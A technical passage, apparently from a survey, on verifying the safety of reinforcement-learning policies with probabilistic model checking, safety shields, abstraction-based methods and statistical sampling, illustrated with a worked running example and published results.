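With θ = 0.2, this shield always blocks the risky method in Choose. The safe method passes for h = 1 and h = 5, with scores of 0.90 and 0.804. For h = 7 it scores only 0.782, so the shield falls back on the safest action. A developer who lengthens the window may therefore have to relax the threshold.

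A short window can miss a danger until it is too late to avoid. In an example from *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a robot that looks two squares ahead can avoid a vat of acid directly in its path, but it steps onto a conveyor belt that carries it into another vat outside its window. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), Ju, Peters and Arenz compared window lengths for a simulated four-legged robot, using a neural network to predict whether it would avoid failure over the next H steps. Longer windows were better at preventing failures that a short-sighted check would miss, but they made the network harder to train and could make it too cautious in unfamiliar conditions. With learned models, errors also build up from one prediction to the next, which is another reason to keep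 the window short. Thomas and colleagues tried windows of five and ten steps and found ten slightly better.

An agent can pass a safety check at every step and still accumulate risk, because each check may permit some new risk. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) limits the total by setting a threshold εₜ for each step t. The agent may take its preferred action only if the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, with a backup policy in control afterwards, is below εₜ. Otherwise the backup policy acts. If the backup policy is safe enough from the initial state and the thresholds sum to at most ε, the total risk stays within ε. For an episode of T steps, each threshold can be ε/T, so a total risk of 0.01 over 1,000 steps allows 0.00001 per step. Over unlimited time the thresholds must shrink, for example as ε/2, ε/4, ε/8 and so on, which leaves the agent less and less freedom to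 depart from the backup policy.

A verifier also should not reapply the original threshold at every check. The "Always safe" policy has a 0.48 probability of success within four steps, but this falls to 0.30 if its first attempt returns it to Start. The drop does not mean the policy has become worse, because the average over all outcomes of the first attempt is still 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.48.

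Wang and Gros prove the corresponding result for safety and base a replanning rule on it. Each new plan for the rest of the mission must have a safety probability at least γ times that of the previous plan, measured from the current state. If the first plan is safe with probability S₀, the whole mission is safe with probability at least S₀ multiplied by the γ of every replan. With S₀ = 0.95 and 100 replans at γ = 0.9995, this bound is about 0.90. The agent can always satisfy the rule by keeping its previous plan.

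### Why not require safety forever?

Many missions and episodes end, and Wu and colleagues accept that finite-time safety is often enough for them. Deadlines can also matter in their own right. "Always safe" meets a requirement to succeed eventually with probability at least 0.7, but that is little use to someone who needs the result within four steps.

Over unlimited time, any constant risk of failure per step makes failure certain. An unbounded safety requirement therefore cannot distinguish an agent that fails with probability 0.001 per step from one that fails with probability one in a million, because both have zero probability of staying safe forever. With a bound of 1,000 steps, their failure probabilities are about 0.63 and 0.001. Such risks can be unavoidable. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* (2021) notes that if random disturbances have no maximum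 size, the probability of staying safe is below 1 even over an arbitrarily short interval.

The risk need not be constant for this to happen. Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative Model-Checking of Controlled Discrete-Time Markov Processes*, consider a safe set where the probability of remaining for m steps is at most some β < 1 under every policy and from every starting state. The probability of remaining for n × m steps is then at most βⁿ, which falls to zero as n grows.

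### How quickly bounded values approach the unbounded one

For a fixed policy, the probability of reaching a target within k steps converges to the probability of ever reaching it as k grows. Tkachev and colleagues show that the maximum over all policies converges too. The minimum also converges in any MDP with finitely many states and actions, but it may not if there are infinitely many actions. In their counterexample, the agent first picks a whole number, which then falls by one at every step, and the agent fails when the number reaches 1. For any horizon k, the agent can avoid failure by picking a large enough number, so the minimum probability of failing within k steps is zero. But every choice eventually leads to failure, so the minimum probability of ever failing is one.

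The same authors' bound on remaining in a set also gives a speed of convergence. In the running example, no policy can leave the task undecided for two steps with probability above 0.6. After 2n steps, the maximum and minimum probabilities of success are therefore within 0.6ⁿ of their unbounded values. The exact gap is 0.75 × 0.6ⁿ for "always safe" and 0.25 × 0.6ⁿ⁻¹ for the best policy:

| Policy | Unbounded value | Steps until within 0.01 | Steps until within 0.001 |
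|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0.75 | 18 | 26 |
| Best policy for each horizon | 0.75 | 16 | 24 |
| Always risky | 0.50 | 2 | 2 |

Other models can converge much more slowly. According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), the number of steps one can prove sufficient in advance is exponential, although far fewer are typically enough. Interval iteration, described earlier, does not require choosing that number beforehand. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) proves that, on a suitably simplified model, the method's bounds come from the finite-horizon probabilities of reaching the target and of reaching the state to avoid. For "always safe", the bounds at each horizon are the two columns of the table that compares reaching Success with avoiding Failure.

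## Checking a trained policy against safety and performance requirements

A developer who has trained an agent wants to know whether its policy meets a requirement. If the environment has a known model with finitely many states, a verifier can answer in five stages:

1. Write the environment as an MDP, usually in PRISM's modelling language, and label the states that the requirement mentions, such as "success" and "failure".
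2. Ask the policy for its action in the initial state. Add every state to which that action can lead, with its probability, and ignore all other actions. Repeat this for each new state until no more appear.
3. Run the backward recursion for k steps on the resulting Markov chain.
4. Compare the result with the threshold.
5. If the full MDP is small enough, compute the best value that any policy could achieve, and compare the result with that too.

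For the "always safe" policy, the second stage keeps all of the running example's eight transitions except the two that belong to the risky method. The policy succeeds within ten steps with probability 0.692, below the required minimum of 0.7. Another policy could meet this requirement, because the best possible probability is 0.7176. If the minimum were 0.75, no policy could meet it within ten steps, so more training would not help.

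The verifier queries the policy as a black-box function that takes a state and returns an action, so a larger neural network only makes each query slower. If the policy uses the number of steps left, the verifier explores time-augmented states instead of the original ones. The policy that uses the risky method on its fifth and last attempt reaches 28 time-augmented states.

### Two requirements at once

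Suppose the agent must succeed within ten steps with probability at least 0.7 and fail with probability at most 0.25. It has time for five attempts, and a risky attempt always ends the task, so only six deterministic policies behave differently:

| First risky attempt | Success within 10 steps | Failure within 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2nd | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 3rd | 0.660 | 0.340 |
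| 4th | 0.696 | 0.304 |
| 5th | 0.718 | 0.282 |
| Never | 0.692 | 0.231 |

Only the policy in the fifth row succeeds often enough, but it exceeds the failure limit. The only policy within that limit is "Always safe", in the last row.

A randomised policy can meet both requirements. Let the agent use the safe method for its first four attempts and take the risky method on the fifth with probability p. It reaches the fifth attempt with probability 0.1296, so

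P(success) = 0.6917 + 0.0259p

P(failure) = 0.2306 + 0.0518p.

The first requirement holds if p is at least 0.321, and the second if p is at most 0.375. With p = 0.35, the agent succeeds with probability 0.7008 and fails with probability 0.2487.

Each policy can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its success and failure probabilities. Choosing at random between two policies gives a point on the line between them. The line from "always safe" to the switching policy passes through the region that satisfies both requirements, although neither policy meets both on its own. Meeting joint requirements can therefore require randomisation, even though meeting a single requirement of this type never does. To meet this joint requirement, the policy must also track the step count, because no memoryless policy, randomised or not, succeeds with probability above 0.692.

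Training on a weighted reward is unlikely to find such a policy. Suppose the agent receives 1 for success and loses w for failure. On the last attempt, the safe method has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.1w and the risky one 0.5 − 0.5w. The agent should therefore always take the risky method there if w is below 0.5, and never if w is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 every value of p is equally good, so no penalty makes the agent prefer p = 0.35. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) mentions handling several objectives as one reason to train randomised policies.

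The randomised policy satisfies the requirements only on average over its random choices. The agent could instead choose at random before each run, following the switching policy in 35% of runs and "always safe" in the rest. The overall probabilities would be the same, but the agent would fail with probability 0.282 when following the switching policy. A developer who objects to this needs a stricter requirement, such as a limit on the probability of failure that holds for every outcome of the random choice.

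To check a given policy against both requirements, the verifier builds one Markov chain and runs the recursion on it twice, once for each requirement. The multi-objective methods described earlier are needed only to search for a policy that meets both.

### COOL-MC

COOL-MC (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) automates this procedure for neural networks. It connects Storm to OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of training environments. The developer supplies a PRISM model and a trained network. The tool queries the network in each state it reaches, then passes the finished chain to Storm.

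Following only the policy's chosen actions can make the model much smaller. In one benchmark, a taxi must deliver passengers without running out of fuel. The MDP has 8,576 states, but the trained policy reaches only 252 of them. In another, an agent must avoid two moving obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. The MDP has about 1.1 million states and 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB. The policy's Markov chain had almost as many states but only 29 million transitions, and Storm could analyse it. On a 12 × 12 grid, even the chain was too large.

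Building the chain takes most of the time, because the tool has to query the network once per state. For a simplified version of the Atari game James Bond, building took about 2,000 seconds and checking took 0.28 seconds. The property checked appears to have a step bound, and the game ends within 15 steps with probability 0.23. An electricity-grid benchmark also seems to use a step bound, and its trained controller causes a blackout within 1,000 steps with probability 0.02.

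COOL-MC can also check what happens when the agent's sensors are less precise than they were in training. Suppose the taxi's fuel gauge cannot distinguish between 8, 9 and 10 units. The tool then allows every action the network would choose at any of those three levels. Some states may therefore have more than one allowed action, so the result is an MDP, whose minimum and maximum probabilities bound the taxi's performance.

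The original tool required deterministic policies. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) extended the approach to randomised policies, for which the verifier follows every action with positive probability. This can remove most of the reduction in model size, since neural networks usually give every action at least a small probability. For this reason, *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross, 2025) found that policies running on simulated quantum circuits and conventional policies produced chains of exactly the same size.

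COOL-MC still accepts only memoryless policies. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) suggests working around this by adding the relevant history to the state.

The sepsis study also shows why it is useful to compare a policy with the best and worst possible ones. Its model has 717 states, built from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients, and 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. The survival probability is 0.8751 under the best policy and 0.633 under the worst, so the choice of treatment changes it by at most about 0.24. The trained network also reached 0.8751, which is unsurprising because it first learned to imitate the optimal policy that Storm had computed and then trained behind a filter that replaced every suboptimal action. The model is a benchmark and not a guide to treating patients.

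### Networks whose weights a language model wrote

COOL-MC can check a network regardless of how it was produced. In the work on weight-space programming introduced earlier, Gross had a language model write all the weights of small policy networks directly, without training. The language model received the PRISM code, the requirement and a short description of the task. It could then revise the weights in two ways. In "dataset repair", it received the states where its network's action was suboptimal. In "model-checking repair", it received the probability that Storm had computed, a sample of the network's actions and one simulated episode.

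The main experiment used two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, and three environments: a slippery frozen lake, a taxi-like transporter and a simple stock market. Each combination ran three times. In all 18 runs, the first network the language model wrote achieved the highest possible probability of reaching the goal, which was 0.822 on the lake and 1 in the other two environments.

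Two of the transporter networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of the states but still completed both jobs with probability 1. They made mistakes only in states they never reached or where the mistake did not affect the outcome.

A separate test of six runs added a safety requirement. The transporter had to finish two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger while its fuel was below 4 units. All six runs ended with a network that met this requirement with probability 1. In one run, the first network already did so, although it chose optimal actions in only 37.9% of states. Dataset repair raised this share to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0, evidently because the few remaining errors were in states critical to the requirement. One round of model-checking repair brought the probability back to 1.

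Gross also checked the six transporter networks from the main experiment on three jobs, although the language models had written them for two. Four networks completed the third job with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. The original check could not have shown this because it stopped at the end of the second job.

All the properties in this work are unbounded. A network that reaches its goal with probability 1 may still miss a deadline, and the results do not show how long these networks take. Storm could check this on the same chains with a step-bounded query.

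### Bounded PCTL in MASA

The software library MASA supports only properties with a step bound because, according to MASA's *Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic (PCTL)*, these match the finite runs that developers use in training and simulation. The library first builds the induced Markov chain. For each state, it then computes the sequence of probabilities up to the bound B and compares the last one with the threshold.

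The sequence shows the shortest horizon at which a policy meets a requirement. For "always safe" and a success probability of at least 0.5, that horizon is six steps.

MASA can store the chain in two forms. The dense form is a table with one entry for every pair of states, so a million states would need a trillion entries. The compact form lists only each state's possible next states and their probabilities. If each state has at most three next states, as in the running example, a million states need at most three million listed next states and as many probabilities. When the model is unknown or too large, the library estimates the probabilities from sampled runs.

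The documentation defines "safe for B steps with probability at least p" as the negation of "unsafe within B steps with probability at least 1 − p". A policy whose probability of staying safe is exactly p therefore does not satisfy the formula, although in standard PCTL it does. For example, the "Always safe" policy avoids Failure for four steps with probability exactly 0.84, so it meets a threshold of 0.84 under the standard definition but not under the documentation's.

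### Policies over continuous states

A pole's angle or a car's speed can take infinitely many values, so a verifier cannot query the policy in every state. The usual procedure still works from one exact starting state, because a finite number of steps with finitely many random outcomes can reach only finitely many states. Verification becomes difficult when it must cover a range of starting states.

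Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with an abstraction, a finite model whose states are regions of the original state space. Their algorithm, MOSAIC, uses boxes, such as all angles between 1 and 2 degrees combined with a range of speeds. It builds the model outwards from the boxes that contain the starting states:

1. Split each box until the network chooses the same action throughout each part. The algorithm calculates bounds on the network's output over a part, and halves it again if they leave the action undecided.
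2. For each part, calculate a new box that contains every state to which the action can lead.
3. Stop after k steps, or earlier if a box contains a failure state.

The result is an ordinary MDP whose choices represent the verifier's uncertainty about which part of a box the true state is in, not the agent's actions. The maximum probability of failure over these choices is therefore an upper bound on the true probability from every state in the box. This bound may be well above the true value, because the new boxes also contain states that the system cannot reach and because a single failure state makes the whole box count as a failure.

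Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on two balancing tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, in which every action had a 0.2 probability of being executed twice by accident. They reached a horizon of seven steps. The pendulum model grew to about 160,000 states and took roughly 50 minutes to analyze, while the cart model grew to 75,000 states and took roughly 30 minutes. For part of the pendulum's starting range, the upper bound on the probability of failure was zero, which proves that the controller cannot fail there within seven steps. Splitting the starting boxes into smaller ones enlarged the range that could be proven safe.

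Randomised policies need a different abstraction, because the action probabilities vary within a region. Bacci and Parker (2022) used interval MDPs, in which each transition probability has a lower and an upper bound. The verifier computes the highest failure probability consistent with all the intervals.

The running example shows why the intervals must be narrow. Suppose the agent takes the risky method on its fifth attempt with probability 0.35, but the verifier can only bound this probability between 0.3 and 0.4. The verifier can then guarantee only that the success probability is at least 0.6995 and the failure probability is at most 0.2513, so it cannot confirm either requirement, although the policy meets both. Narrowing the interval to between 0.33 and 0.37 changes these bounds to 0.7002 and 0.2497, which are enough to confirm both requirements.

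Bacci and Parker narrow the intervals by splitting regions until the action probabilities within each one differ by less than a chosen amount. They also compared different shapes of region. To save time, the algorithm can merge a new region into an earlier one that contains it. This table lists some of their results:

| Task | Horizon | Regions | Allowed spread | Merging | Bound on failure | Minutes |
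|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | Yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | No | 0.006 | 91 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Octagons | 0.1 | Yes | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons | 0.33 | No | 0.031 | 152 |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.057 | 71 |

The three rows for the bouncing ball describe the same policy and starting range. The true probability of failure is zero, so the bound of 0.63 came entirely from the abstraction. A high bound is therefore not evidence that a policy is unsafe, though a low bound does prove it safe up to the horizon.

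These horizons are short. They were typically the longest the method could handle within three hours, and most of that time went into building the abstraction. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units.

### Single decisions and whole trajectories

Much of the research on verifying neural policies leaves out the environment and checks one decision at a time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls this step-wise verification and contrasts it with multi-step verification, which covers the interaction between the policy and its environment.

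A step-wise check determines whether any input in a given set makes the network produce an output from a given unsafe set. In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead. The inputs are all the sensor readings that this situation could produce, allowing for noise, and the unsafe output is "forward". The verifier needs the network but no model of how the robot moves. The problem is still NP-hard, but several mature tools exist, and an annual competition compares them on shared benchmarks.

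Such a check can be both too weak and too strict. In the running example, a natural rule is never to take the risky method in Choose. The "Always safe" policy passes, but the check does not reveal that this policy fails within ten steps with probability 0.231. The randomised policy with p = 0.35 breaks the rule, although it meets both ten-step requirements. According to the survey, even a policy that is robust at every single step can become unsafe over a long run as small errors build up.

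Step-wise checks suit requirements about the action itself, such as never exceeding a dose, and they work without a trustworthy model of the environment. Requirements about outcomes need a multi-step check, which far fewer tools offer. The survey's comparison of methods contains only three multi-step entries, and Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for them. They consider the computation needed to follow whole trajectories the main obstacle.

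### Shields

A shield blocks single actions, but it decides which ones to block by looking at the steps that follow. The one from *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, described earlier, sets a fixed limit on an action's risk over the next h steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) instead compares each action with the safest one available. With a parameter δ between 0 and 1, a shield of this type permits an action if

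δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (lowest risk of any action).

At δ = 1 it permits only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it permits all actions. The risks are stored in a table, so the developer can change δ while the agent is running.

A relative limit can have odd effects. Suppose δ is 1/3 and the shield looks ahead to the end of a ten-step run. In Choose, the risky method always has a 0.5 risk of failure. On the first attempt, with nine steps left, the safe method has a risk of 0.231. The risky method is only 2.2 times as dangerous, so the shield permits it, even though using it lowers the agent's chance of success. On the last attempt, with one step left, the safe method has a risk of 0.1. The risky method is now five times as dangerous, so the shield blocks it, even though using it would raise the agent's chance of success.

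Neither type of shield limits the total probability of failure. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that a shield that does limit it cannot also permit every safe policy. For example, suppose a fair coin sends the agent left or right, and on each side it can take either a harmless action or one that fails with probability 0.2. The total risk must not exceed 0.1. A policy that takes the dangerous action on only one side is safe, since its total risk is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, but one that takes it on both sides has a total risk of 0.2. When the agent is on one side, the shield has no information about what it would have done on the other. The shield therefore has to block the dangerous action on at least one side, which interferes with the safe policy that takes the action only there.

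*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this problem by making the agent decide in advance how to divide the risk. Each state includes a risk allowance. The agent chooses a probability for each action and an allowance for each possible next state, and the average of the new allowances must not exceed the current one. No state may receive an allowance below the lowest risk achievable from it. Every memoryless policy on this enlarged model stays within the original risk limit.

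For the running example with ten steps, the agent starts with an allowance of 0.25. A safe attempt uses up 0.1. The other 0.15 goes to the 0.6 chance of returning to Start, which gives that state an allowance of 0.15 / 0.6 = 0.25 again. The allowance therefore stays at 0.25 until the last attempt, when the agent may take the risky method with probability p as long as

0.1(1 − p) + 0.5p ≤ 0.25.

This gives p ≤ 0.375, the same limit as before. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also restricts the agent's action probabilities and extends the guarantee to models learned from data, where the guarantee holds with a stated confidence.

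A shield used during training can make the underlying policy worse. According to *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an agent that never experiences the penalty for an unsafe action has no reason to avoid it. In most of the paper's experiments, policies trained behind a shield behaved less safely than policies trained without one. A developer who plans to remove the shield after training should therefore check the policy on its own. If the shield stays, the verifier can treat the policy and shield as a single policy that takes the action left after the shield's correction.

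### What a failed check gives the developer

Comparing the computed probability with the threshold shows how far the policy is from it, and comparing it with the best possible value shows whether a better policy exists. In the original COOL-MC experiments, a trained agent on the frozen lake fell into the water with probability 0.18. Gross later calculated that the highest possible probability of reaching the goal is 0.822, so almost all of the agent's failures were unavoidable on that lake rather than the result of poor training. Only a change to the task or the requirement could reduce them.

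The recursion also gives a value for every state, which helps the developer find bad decisions. In the frozen lake, Gross and colleagues traced the danger to one part of the grid. The agent always reached a certain square safely, but if it slipped sideways from there, its chance of reaching the goal dropped to 0.76.

In the running example, the "always safe" policy misses the success requirement by 0.008. The values for each state and step count show that its only bad decision is on the last attempt, and that changing it would add 0.026.

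A failed check can also produce a counterexample. For a step-wise check, this is a single input that leads to an unsafe action. For a limit on a probability, one path is rarely enough, and the verifier instead collects paths until their total probability exceeds the limit. The switching policy fails with probability 0.282, and four paths are enough to show that this is above 0.25:

| Path to Failure | Probability |
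|---|---|
| First attempt (safe) fails | 0.1000 |
| Fifth attempt (risky) fails | 0.0648 |
| Second attempt (safe) fails | 0.0600 |
| Third attempt (safe) fails | 0.0360 |
| Total | 0.2608 |

The second most likely path to failure is the gamble at the end, even though the agent reaches it in only about one run in eight.

For large networks, the developer may want a map of all the inputs that lead to unsafe actions. Marzari and colleagues describe how such maps can guide further training or show where the agent needs a backup policy. Exact maps are slow to compute. On a benchmark for aircraft collision avoidance, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a sampling method covered 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds.

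With a continuous state space, an upper bound above the limit may mean that the policy is unsafe or that the abstraction is too coarse, so the developer first has to rule out a false alarm. MOSAIC splits the starting boxes that seem unsafe and recomputes their bounds until each box passes or becomes too small to split further.

Checks can also expose weaknesses in a policy that meets its requirements. In the sepsis study, Gross removed the network's inputs one at a time and recomputed the survival probability. The network depended mainly on how much fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours, and much less on the patient's condition. It may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose, which could fail on patients unlike those in the model.

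After any repair, the verifier has to check every requirement again. For example, changing the "always safe" policy to use the risky method on the last attempt meets the success requirement but exceeds the limit on failure.

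## Estimating from sampled runs and imperfect models

When a model is unknown or too large for the exact methods of the previous section, a tester can use statistical model checking to estimate the same quantities from simulated runs. These estimates describe the simulator, and any difference between it and the real environment matters more as the horizon grows.

### Why a finite horizon suits sampling

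After k steps, a run has either reached the target or missed the deadline, so the tester knows when to stop and how to count the run. Without a horizon, the tester can stop an undecided run only after showing that it can no longer reach the target. Budde and colleagues explain that a tool can detect this by recording the states it has visited, but it then loses a main advantage of simulation, the need to store only the current state.

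Sampling also works for any policy, including one that uses its whole history, because the tester only has to run it.

### How many runs are enough

Let p be the true probability of reaching the target within k steps, and let p̂ be the share of n independent runs that reach it. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

The right-hand side is at most δ if

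n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

A precision of ±0.01 with 95% confidence (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05) requires 18,445 runs. This number doesn't depend on the horizon or the number of states, although a longer horizon makes each run longer.

Halving the error ε quadruples the number of runs required. For example, "Always safe" succeeds within ten steps with probability 0.6917, just below a threshold of 0.7. An interval of ±0.01 around the estimate will usually contain the threshold, so it won't show which side the probability is on. An interval of ±0.004 lies wholly below 0.7 whenever the estimate is within 0.004 of the true probability, but it requires 115,278 runs.

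Hoeffding's inequality also requires more runs than necessary to estimate probabilities. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the number of successes, needs at most 9,701 runs for ±0.01. Budde and colleagues recommend it over the textbook interval based on the normal distribution, which can miss the true value too often. In their 2024 survey of tools, five of the eight that accept a fixed number of runs used a sound method for probabilities, but only two of the ten that let the user choose the precision did.

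### Sampling an average cost

For an expected total, the number of runs also depends on how widely the total can vary. If it always lies between a and b, Hoeffding's inequality requires

n ≥ (b − a)² · ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

When each step earns between 0 and r_max, the total over k steps lies between 0 and k · r_max, so the number of runs n needed for a fixed error grows with k². Estimating the total to within ±r_max at 95% confidence takes 185 runs for 10 steps, 18,445 for 100 and about 1.8 million for 1,000. If the acceptable error grows in proportion to k, the number of runs stays the same.

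Estimating the average total cost takes far fewer runs when the total is known to lie in a narrower range. In the running example, no step costs more than 6, so ten steps cost between 0 and 60, and estimating the average to within 0.1 takes 663,999 runs. The total for "always safe" can only be between 5 and 25, which reduces the number of runs to 73,778.

For a fixed number of runs, Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the whole distribution of totals at once. Its interval for the average is never wider than Hoeffding's and can be half as wide. With 18,445 runs of "always safe", it gives the probability of staying within each possible budget to ±0.01, with 95% confidence that all these bounds hold together.

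Estimating average total reward reliably from sampled runs requires some limit on the total. Budde and colleagues tested the normal interval on a chain in which about one run in 1,000 earns a very large reward. With 500 runs, the supposed 95% interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time, because most sets of 500 runs included no such run. A finite horizon limits the total. Without one, a reward that accumulates around a loop has no maximum. Budde and colleagues prove that a tester can still cut runs off at a safe point, but for a chain with five states, their formula puts that point beyond 500 million steps.

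### When no run fails

Safety tests often end without a failure. If the true failure probability is p, then n independent runs all avoid failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, this first falls below 0.05 at n = 2,995. A tester who sees no failures in 2,995 runs can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001. Estimating the probability to within ±0.001 at the same confidence would take about 1.8 million runs using Hoeffding's inequality.

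The rule can reject good policies. A policy that fails with probability 0.0001 per run has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 runs. A tester who wants to allow one failure needs about 4,740 runs and has to decide this in advance. A tester who instead starts again after each failure, until 2,995 runs in a row succeed, would eventually approve almost any policy.

### Estimating rare events

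A fixed error bound such as ±0.01 is of little use for a rare event, so the error should be relative to the probability being estimated. Estimating a probability p to within 10% of its value at 95% confidence takes roughly 384/p runs. That would be about 17 billion runs for the near-collision probability of 2.3 in 100 million that von Essen and Giannakopoulou calculated for ACAS X.

Importance sampling makes the event more common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. Suppose a tester wants the probability that 20 safe attempts in a row return the agent to Start, which is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. The tester can simulate with a return probability of 0.9 instead of 0.6, so that about 12% of runs contain all 20 returns. Each of these runs counts as (0.6/0.9)²⁰, or 0.0003, instead of 1. The expected value of the estimate is still 0.6²⁰, but reaching the same relative precision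 takes only about 1/3,800 as many runs.

Splitting leaves the probabilities unchanged and divides the event into stages. Here the tester could first estimate the probability of five returns, which is 0.078, then start new runs from that point to estimate the probability of the next five, and so on. The product of the four estimates is an estimate of the probability of the whole event.

Importance sampling requires control over the simulator's probabilities, and splitting requires being able to save and restore its state. Both also depend on knowing how the event happens. If importance sampling favours one route to failure and makes another almost impossible, the estimate can look precise but be far too low.

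### Stopping early

A sequential test checks the evidence after every run and stops as soon as it is strong enough. The best-known version is the sequential probability ratio test. To decide whether a success probability is above or below 0.7, the tester might choose the values 0.71 and 0.69. After m successes in n runs, the ratio of their likelihoods is

(0.71/0.69)ᵐ · (0.29/0.31)ⁿ⁻ᵐ.

For an error probability of 5% in each direction, the tester accepts the policy when the ratio reaches 19 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/19. "Always risky", with a success probability of 0.5, would fail this test after about 155 runs on average. The success probability of "Always safe" lies between 0.69 and 0.71, where the 5% error limits do not apply.

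The tester cannot get the same saving by recomputing an ordinary confidence interval after every run and stopping when it looks good. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of being wrong at a sample size fixed in advance, but checking it repeatedly raises the chance that it will be wrong at least once. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with the standard intervals, a tester who continues indefinitely is certain to encounter an interval that excludes the true value.

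One remedy is to divide the permitted error probability δ among the looks, for example by allowing 6δ/(π²i²) at look i, which sums to δ over infinitely many looks. A confidence sequence gives the same protection and is less conservative, because it accounts for the data that successive estimates share.

### Sampling for the best policy

Evaluating one policy by sampling is easy because every run helps estimate the same value. Finding the best policy requires comparing many. An MDP with 40 states, two actions in each and a horizon of ten has 2⁴⁰⁰ deterministic step-counting policies. Picking the highest of many estimates also biases the result upward. If 100 policies all succeed with probability 0.5 and each gets 100 runs, the highest estimate will typically be about 0.62.

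*Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Roohi and colleagues, 2020) combines sampling with the backward recursion to avoid testing whole policies. The algorithm counts how often each action leads to each next state and uses these counts to compute a lower and an upper bound on the best achievable probability for every state, action and number of steps left. It then samples the action with the highest upper bound, since that action might be the best. It stops when both bounds for the initial state lie on the same side of the threshold.

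Showing that some policy exceeds a given probability of meeting the requirement is much easier than showing that none does, because one good policy is enough. On a random MDP with 40 states, five actions and a horizon of ten, the highest probability any policy achieved was about 0.167. The algorithm needed 390 iterations on average to show that some policy exceeds 0.08, but 30,949 to show that none exceeds 0.26. In each iteration, it sampled every undecided state once for each number of steps left.

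The algorithm gave the right answer in every test, but its proof has a weakness. The algorithm checks its bounds after every iteration, although each bound is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. Kueffner and colleagues reviewed related methods that repeatedly sample an MDP, infer intervals for its probabilities and solve the resulting model, and they found this error in most of them. Their tool uses confidence sequences instead. In their experiments on unbounded reachability, it needed about 50 times fewer samples on average than the only earlier method they considered sound. The most efficient version of the tool estimates the average value of the next state without first estimating each transition probability.

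### How model error grows with the horizon

More runs reduce the sampling error but not the errors of the simulator. Suppose that for every state and action, the model's distribution over next states is within ε of the true one in total variation. This means that the two distributions never differ by more than ε in the probability they give to any set of next states. For any policy, the model's k-step reachability probability is then wrong by at most

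1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ ≤ kε.

To prove this, we run the agent in the model and in the real environment side by side, starting from the same state and using the same random choices by the policy. Two distributions within ε of each other overlap by at least 1 − ε, so we can draw the two next states jointly so that they are equal with probability at least 1 − ε. The two runs therefore stay identical for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. They can differ in whether they reach the target only if they separate.

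The same argument covers rewards. If each step's reward depends on the state and action and lies between 0 and r_max, the step after i transitions can differ only if the runs have already separated, which has probability at most iε. Adding up the steps from i = 0 to k − 1 gives a total error of at most

ε · r_max · k(k − 1)/2.

For ε = 0.001, the bounds are as follows.

| Horizon | Largest error in a probability | Largest error in a total reward |
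|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.045 × r_max |
| 100 | 0.095 | 4.95 × r_max |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 499.5 × r_max |

A model's error can equal the first bound. If every step has a 0.001 chance of a fatal accident that the model leaves out, the agent fails within 100 steps with probability 0.095, but this probability is zero in the model. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove the same bound for any property of the first k steps, even when the model merges or splits states of the real system. They also show that such an error is hard to notice. In this example, an observer who sees one 100-step run and has to guess whether it came from the model or the real system would be right at most about 55% of the time.

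The actual error is often smaller than the bound. Suppose the safe method really succeeds with probability 0.29 and fails with probability 0.11, instead of 0.30 and 0.10, which is an error of 0.01 in total variation. "Always safe" then succeeds within ten steps with probability 0.669 instead of 0.692. The difference of 0.023 is well below the bound of 0.096, because "go" has no error and the agent has usually finished before its fifth attempt.

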